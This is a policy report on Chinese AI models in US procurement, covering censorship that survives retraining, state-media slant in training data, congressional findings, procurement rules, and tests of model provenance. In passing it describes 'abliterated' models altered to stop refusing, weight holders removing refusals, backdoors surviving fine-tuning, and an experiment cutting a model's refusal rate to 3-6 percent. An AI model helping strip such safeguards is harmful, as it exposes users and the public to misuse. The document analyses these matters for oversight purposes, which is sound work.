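In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. For the retraining it used about 40,000 prompts in several languages, covering about 300 subjects that experts had identified as censored.

Later tests suggest that this worked, except when the model was compressed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search to find subjects that models avoid. A 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 did well at full precision, but a compressed copy again gave refusals in line with the Party's position. Retraining had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without removing it. Many buyers run compressed models to save on hardware, so they should test the compressed copy and not rely on results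 for the original.

Refusals are also the easiest part to remove. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, distinguishes censorship from "guidance", where the model answers but selects and frames the facts as officials would. It asked R1 in Chinese how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. Chinese propaganda directives had told journalists to stress solidarity and not to look back at who was responsible, and R1's answer took a similar approach. Some developers have released "abliterated" versions of DeepSeek models, altered to stop them refusing, but Colville and colleagues report that these still gave guided answers.

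Colville and colleagues also tested products that other companies had built on Chinese models. They looked at models from ten companies, including the Chinese originals, and found some guidance in all of them. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen3 repeated Beijing's views about China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The study relied on close reading of selected answers, so it shows that guidance can survive further training but not how much of it usually does. A developer who fine-tunes a model on local languages may never have tried to remove the guidance.

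Distillation seems to pass on less of the censorship. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and gave both models 152 pairs of similar questions, with one question in each pair about China. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new one described "internment-type facilities". CTGT had built its model for financial calculations, so the training examples may have contained little political content. It also tested only one pair of models.

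CrowdStrike found the opposite for a different fault when it tested a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's answers. The political descriptions often affected this model's code even more strongly than R1's. It would therefore be premature for a rule to exempt distilled models or to treat them all as Chinese.

### State media in everyone's training data

A government can also influence models it has no power to regulate, because developers everywhere collect text from the internet, and states with controlled media publish a lot of it for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed article in Nature, traces this process in six studies.

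The researchers first gathered about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They then searched for matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of the total but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other people had copied the text. A developer who blocked official Chinese websites would therefore still collect most of these documents.

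Commercial models have evidently learned from such text. When researchers gave the models the first ten words of distinctive official phrases, they correctly completed 3 to almost 10 percent of them.

To measure the effect, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one answered that it was not and referred to a "people's democracy". Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, so adding Chinese text alone does not explain the result.

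The same pattern appears in products that people use. GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the same for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, Waight and colleagues found that models gave more favourable answers about governments with tighter control of the media. This result is only a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that each study alone could have a more innocent explanation. They think the influence has been unintentional so far but gives governments a reason to seek it deliberately.

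This mechanism might also explain why DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine accurately in English and Ukrainian but partly followed the Kremlin's line in Russian. CEPA, a Washington think tank, attributes that finding to an audit by the nonprofit Policy Genome. Chinese law doesn't require models to follow the Kremlin's line, but Russian state media could have supplied the training text. The audit asked only seven questions, so this explanation is a guess.

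American and European models also have political preferences. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to rate policies and varied which government endorsed them. When the models also had to justify their scores, GPT-5 gave policies an average of 82 out of 100 when the endorsement was American or European, 70 when it was Chinese and 66 when it was Russian. Claude Sonnet's gap was wider, at 72 for the United States and the European Union and 54 for China. Some of this may be sensible, since an endorsement can indicate a policy's purpose. But an Indian or Brazilian ministry might not want its analysts' software to favor American proposals. A rule against Chinese models would not prevent that, and it would not keep Chinese state media out of an American model.

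### Which faults remain in a local copy

Running a model locally removes faults in the service around it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 in Chinese on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's own API. In some cases the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which a ministry running its own copy of the model would not see.

Some of the censorship is in the weights themselves. *R1dacted* (2025) tested R1 on the researchers' own machines and collected 10,030 prompts that the model censored. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13 percent of the same prompts, mostly with stock answers that praised China. V3 would be expected to censor somewhat fewer of them, because the researchers had selected prompts that R1 censored, but the difference still suggests that DeepSeek added much of the censorship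 in the later stages of training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government.

| Fault | Most likely cause | Does it remain in a local copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | Weak engineering | Yes, though the buyer can add filters and limit the agent's permissions |
| Jailbreaks | Weak engineering | Yes, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals altogether |
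| Worse code in political contexts | Possibly a side effect of political training | Yes, in CrowdStrike's tests of R1 |
| Refusals and official answers | Legal censorship | Yes, except for filters in the developer's service |
| Slant learned from state media | Text on the internet | Yes, in models from any country |

How someone hosts a model can still change its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive to China. R1's answers differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but those from the version of R1 that Amazon hosts did not. This seems to contradict *R1dacted*. Amazon may present prompts to the model differently or add its own instructions, and the audit does not establish which. A ministry therefore can't assume that its copy will behave like DeepSeek's service, Amazon's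 or the copy CAISI tested, and would have to test the model it has installed with its own questions.

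## Can procurement rules reach models built into other products?

An agency can exclude a supplier's model only if it knows which of the products it uses contain that model. A telephone company can identify a Huawei radio by its label, but a company can download a model, train it further and sell it under a new name. In November 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into how widely American products used Chinese models.

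### What the House investigation found

In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened an inquiry into companies' use of Chinese AI with letters to Airbnb, the home-rental company, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They extended it to DoorDash in July, according to IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny* (2026). The letter to DoorDash cited an X post by one of its founders and asked for "information and documents" about the company's use of Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026). All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

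Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had made "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run. That could be as little as $125,000 in total, which would be hard to notice in a large company's accounts.

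Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so an investigator looking for invoices or contracts would have found none. Anysphere's customers learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after an outside developer noticed.

The investigators' broadest measure of adoption is downloads. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model website over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a test system may download the same model every night and a single download can serve millions of customers. The figure also leaves out closed models, which companies cannot download. Airbnb says its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models".

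The investigation found out more about why companies choose Chinese models than about how many do. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately but might need six months to replace one embedded in a larger system.

The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" and, in the parts that Bot Mutiny reviewed, did not accuse them of breaking any law. They also accepted that user data is much less likely to reach China when a company runs the models on American servers. They published some of their evidence but put the rest in a classified annex.

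The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release that announced the findings, names only the two chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino. Both are Republicans, so the findings are not bipartisan, although Democrats have supported similar restrictions, including the No Adversarial AI Act. None of the three companies immediately responded to questions from The Record (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times had earlier called the questions to DoorDash politically driven and warned that such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

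### "Know What Is Running"

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and support American open-weight alternatives.

The House Homeland Security Committee's recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running" matter for all its others. The chairmen argue that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". To make such models traceable, they propose an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording a model's origin.

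The Trump administration has considered a simpler measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without restricting it, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. A contracting officer could check such a disclosure quickly. But the rule would help identify the model behind a product like Composer 2 only if it also covered models that a company had retrained and renamed.

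### One coding assistant, several rules

Suppose a civilian agency buys a coding assistant from a reseller. An American software company built the assistant's model by downloading the weights of a Chinese model and training them further. The company's engineers know this, but the reseller knows only the product's name and price, and the agency knows only what the reseller has told it. The Chinese developer may not know that the product exists.

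If the assistant's weights came from DeepSeek, the DeepSeek order covers it as one of the "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", and the reseller has to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it is supplying a prohibited product. The order does not apply if the weights came from Kimi, so nobody has to report anything under it.

National Law Review's *Order Up* (2025) explains that this inquiry must be "designed to uncover any information in the entity's possession" but need not be a formal audit. A reseller with no record of DeepSeek in its files could therefore make an honest inquiry, find nothing and keep selling the assistant. The rule works only if the reseller passes the duty on to the software company, which has the information.

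A reseller that learns its product contains a banned model must report it to the contracting officer within three business days and send more details ten days later. The officer can grant a waiver for that contract. If several agencies buy through the same contract, the reseller must remove the product promptly when the officer tells it to.

A third rule may apply if the agency buys through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies share. GSA's new clause on large language models took effect on October 19, 2026, and covers products in which such a model is a material feature and handles government data, such as a coding assistant that reads the agency's code. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, contractors must use their best efforts to check subcontractors, obtain written statements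 of compliance from them and report a material violation within 72 hours.

GSA changed its approach to foreign models while drafting the clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". According to the law firm Jenner & Block, that draft would have banned any AI component that a non-American entity made, developed or controlled, including open-source ones. It would have barred the assistant whether its weights came from DeepSeek, Kimi or a French company.

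The June draft instead extended duties to every company in the model's supply chain, including developers with no part in the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the draft's more risk-based approach to foreign ownership but called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download has no contract with the people who use them, so a reseller cannot impose conditions on the company.

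Under the final clause, contractors need not pass the rules on origin and foreign control down to subcontractors for two kinds of model. One is a "Fully Open Model", whose training code and data are public. The other is an "Open-LLM Component", which must be open-source software available as source code. GSA separately defines an "Open-Weight Model" as one with public weights but without public training code and data. DeepSeek and Kimi fit that definition, so the exemption apparently does not cover them. A supplier might still argue that freely licensed weights count as open source, much as companies could under the connected-vehicle rule.

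GSA's clause does not apply if a contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems. It may not apply, then, when a contractor's programmers use the assistant to write software for an agency that never uses the assistant itself. The DeepSeek order could still apply, because contractors must not use a prohibited product in performing a contract.

### What counts as a DeepSeek product?

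DHS did not define the broad phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations". On any ordinary reading, it covers an assistant built by retraining DeepSeek's weights. It could also cover an assistant whose programmers only asked DeepSeek to fix a few bugs. DHS presumably did not intend that, but the order sets no minimum amount of use.

Section 1532, which applies to the Defense Department, raises the opposite problem. It covers AI that DeepSeek developed and "successor" AI. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes the latter as successor AI developed by DeepSeek and High Flyer affiliates, and warns that its breadth is unclear. On that reading, DeepSeek V4 is a successor to V3, but an American company's retrained version of V3 is not, because DeepSeek did not develop it. The Pentagon could argue that the retrained model is still covered because it contains DeepSeek's work. This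 reading seems more sensible for security, since further training may not remove a backdoor, but the text does not clearly require it.

Distillation is harder to classify. Suppose an American company trains its own model on answers from DeepSeek. The model contains no DeepSeek weights, so it probably falls outside section 1532. Under the DHS order, though, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the company developed the model "using" DeepSeek. That reading would cover some prominent American models, such as NVIDIA's 2025 Llama-Nemotron models, which NVIDIA has said it trained partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1.

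| Model in the assistant | DHS order for civilian agencies | Section 1532 for the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi's weights, retrained by an American company | No | Not without further guidance from the Secretary |
| DeepSeek's weights, retrained by an American company | Yes | Unclear |
| American weights, trained by an American company on DeepSeek's answers | Unclear | Probably not |
| American weights, trained by DeepSeek on its own model's answers | Yes | Yes |

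The last row describes real products. DeepSeek trained versions of Meta's Llama on R1's answers and released them under its own name.

A court might accept a broad reading of the order. The appeals court in Washington, which also hears challenges to FASCSA orders, has sided with the Defense Department over its removal of Anthropic. The decision rested on a broad reading of the 2018 supply-chain act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. It offers only limited guidance because the case involved a different power under that act and did not concern derivative models.

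Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019, an earlier rule against Huawei and four other Chinese companies, has clearer wording. It covers systems in which their equipment is a "substantial or essential component", which the purchasing rules define as a component necessary for the system to work properly. Applied to AI, that test would cover the assistant's base model but not a chatbot that once helped a programmer. Distillation would still need its own rule, because the teaching model is not part of the finished product.

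### Asking the supplier

The simplest way to learn a model's origin is to ask the company that built the product. Cursor's staff knew that Composer 2 came from Kimi, and the company confirmed it after someone found out. A buyer who asked "Which models was this model derived from?" on a purchasing form would have learned this earlier, unless Cursor had lied.

Lying on such a form carries a legal risk. Freshfields expects that defence contractors will have to certify that they comply with the ban on covered AI. A company that knowingly certifies this falsely can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberately avoiding the truth, so a reseller that suspects a problem can't protect itself by not asking. But a reseller that asks and is told a convincing lie has probably done nothing wrong, even though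 the agency still has the prohibited model.

A bill of materials puts these answers in a standard form that computers can search. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for listing software components, already have fields for AI models. For the coding assistant, the bill would name the finished model and the exact version of the Chinese model it came from, with a hash of the original files. If researchers later found a backdoor in that version, the agency could search all its bills of materials in minutes instead of writing to every supplier.

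The hash would identify the file the supplier claims to have started from, but it would not match the finished model because further training changes the weights. The agency would still have to take the supplier's word that the finished model came from that file. Suppliers can also leave out a model they don't know about. If the software company bought its model from another developer that hid the Chinese base, every later bill of materials would also omit that base.

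The list also has to be updated when the product changes. Many assistants send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and the supplier can change either one overnight. A contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice before changing a model and to provide an updated list each time.

### Testing for shared ancestry

Buyers who doubt a supplier's answer can compare the supplier's model with the models it was probably derived from. The method depends on whether they have the model's weights or can only send it questions.

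*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model derives from another using only prompts and the models' answers. The researchers send the same prompts to the suspect model and a possible ancestor, and count how often they agree on the next token. They then compare this with how often unrelated models agree with the ancestor. If the suspect agrees far more often, it is probably a derivative.

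In a trial on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the models that the test identified as derivatives were derivatives, and the test detected 80 to 90 percent of all derivatives. A government could use such a test to decide which suppliers to question, but it would wrongly accuse some companies and miss some derivatives. The largest model in the trial had four billion weights. Kimi K2.5 has about 260 times as many, so the test's accuracy might be different for a product like Composer 2.

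Comparing weights gives stronger evidence. Developers normally start training from random weights, so two models that started separately should not share the same detailed pattern. Further training changes the weights but usually leaves much of the original pattern. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues used these patterns to compare all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They correctly identified every pair with a shared origin, even when one model had gone through a lot of further training.

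A dishonest supplier can defeat the simpler versions of this test by rearranging the model's internal units, much like the rows of a spreadsheet. This doesn't change the model's answers, but it makes a direct comparison of the weights fail. Zhu and colleagues developed another test that first matches units that do the same job in the two models. It still worked after the units were rearranged, and could recognise a model even when parts of it had been retrained from scratch.

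The agency with the coding assistant could not run these tests itself, because the software company keeps its weights secret. The contract could require the company to show the weights to CAISI, which already has copies of the main Chinese models. CAISI could report only whether it found a match, so competitors would not see the weights.

| Method | What the buyer needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
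| Supplier's declaration | An answer from the company that trained the model | Lies, or an earlier supplier's silence |
| Bill of materials | A complete and current list | Missing entries, or a model changed without notice |
| Comparing answers | Access to both models | Heavy retraining; an ancestor that nobody thought to test |
| Comparing weights | Both sets of weights | Refusal to share the weights; some disguises, for the simpler tests |
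| Names left in software or network traffic | Luck and a curious engineer | Removing the name |

Only the last method exposed Composer 2. Anysphere could have avoided discovery by changing one name on its servers.

None of these tests reliably shows whether a model learned from DeepSeek's answers. Comparing weights would correctly find no shared ancestry if the company had started training from its own random weights. Similar answers might suggest distillation, but many models learn from the same websites and imitate one another's phrases. Even the company that runs the teaching model has trouble recognising distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared finding it among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", according to Michigan Public (2026). The developer of an open-weight model like DeepSeek may have no requests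 to search, because a company can generate the answers on its own machines. A rule against distilled models would therefore depend almost entirely on what suppliers admit, and would mostly catch companies that publish their methods, as NVIDIA did.

### What happened under the Huawei rule

Section 889 is the longest-running comparable rule. Its first part, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Its second part, in force since a year later, bars agencies from dealing with contractors that use such equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. Contractors must make the same kind of reasonable inquiry as under a FASCSA order, which doesn't require a formal audit.

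A July 2023 report by GSA's inspector general, *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offer Prohibited Items*, found that contractors were still offering prohibited equipment through GSA's main purchasing programme almost four years after the first part of the rule took effect. GSA relied on contractors' own certifications and a program that searched product listings. The inspector general found both inadequate, and also criticised GSA for doing too little about contractors that repeatedly broke the rule and for having no process to tell agencies they had bought prohibited items.

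Section 889 was harder to enforce because two of the companies it named, Hikvision and Dahua, made cameras that other firms sold under their own brands. A suspicious buyer could open such a camera and inspect its parts, but can't do the same with a coding assistant that runs on someone else's servers. Compliance with the DeepSeek order will therefore probably be worse than with section 889 unless agencies demand better information from suppliers.

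### What nobody outside government can see

DHS has not published a list of the agencies that used DeepSeek before July 2026 or of the products they removed under the DeepSeek order. There is also no public record of how many agencies asked for exceptions, whether CISA granted any, or whether any contractor has reported a prohibited product. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether agencies removed many products, had none to remove, or didn't check.

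The best-documented federal use of a Chinese model involves Alibaba. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a US government website was using one of the company's models to help people search proposed federal regulations. The DeepSeek order doesn't cover Alibaba, so the website did not violate it. The risk was probably small because proposed regulations are public, although a slanted or faulty model could still have hidden relevant results. At the time, Congress was investigating private companies for using Chinese models.

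DHS could publish the number of products found, exceptions granted and reports filed by contractors without revealing which systems were vulnerable. Those figures would show whether the "reasonable inquiry" standard was working. Chinese models are common in American business, so if thousands of contractors checked and none reported a product, the government would have reason to doubt that the inquiries were adequate.

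### Effects on private business

Unlike the second part of section 889, the DeepSeek order and section 1532 do not restrict a contractor's commercial work. A company could sell one version of its coding assistant to agencies and another, built on DeepSeek, to everyone else. This would save money on the commercial version, but the company would have to maintain two products and keep them separate. Small companies in particular may find it easier to drop the model everywhere. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected the order to influence software companies and cloud providers beyond government, but no public figures yet show how many have changed models because of it.

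Cautious legal advice could extend the effect of the Pentagon's ban to other developers. Freshfields's summary of the ban includes AI from any company based in China, although section 1532 leaves companies other than DeepSeek and the High Flyer group to the Secretary's discretion. A contractor that followed the summary would also drop Kimi and Qwen. Supporters of exclusion would welcome that, but it would result from uncertainty about the law rather than a decision by Congress or the Pentagon.

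Companies with no federal contracts have no such reason to stop. Airbnb can keep using Qwen, and DoorDash can keep using Kimi. The chairmen's proposed ban would cover some private companies, such as electricity suppliers using a Chinese model for a high-risk function, but it would not cover most customer service and office work.

Purchasing rules don't stop attackers from using Chinese models, so an agency that removes every such model from its own systems still has to defend those systems against people who use them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, someone used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The committee also described an experiment that lowered the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, at an estimated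 cost of $4,400.
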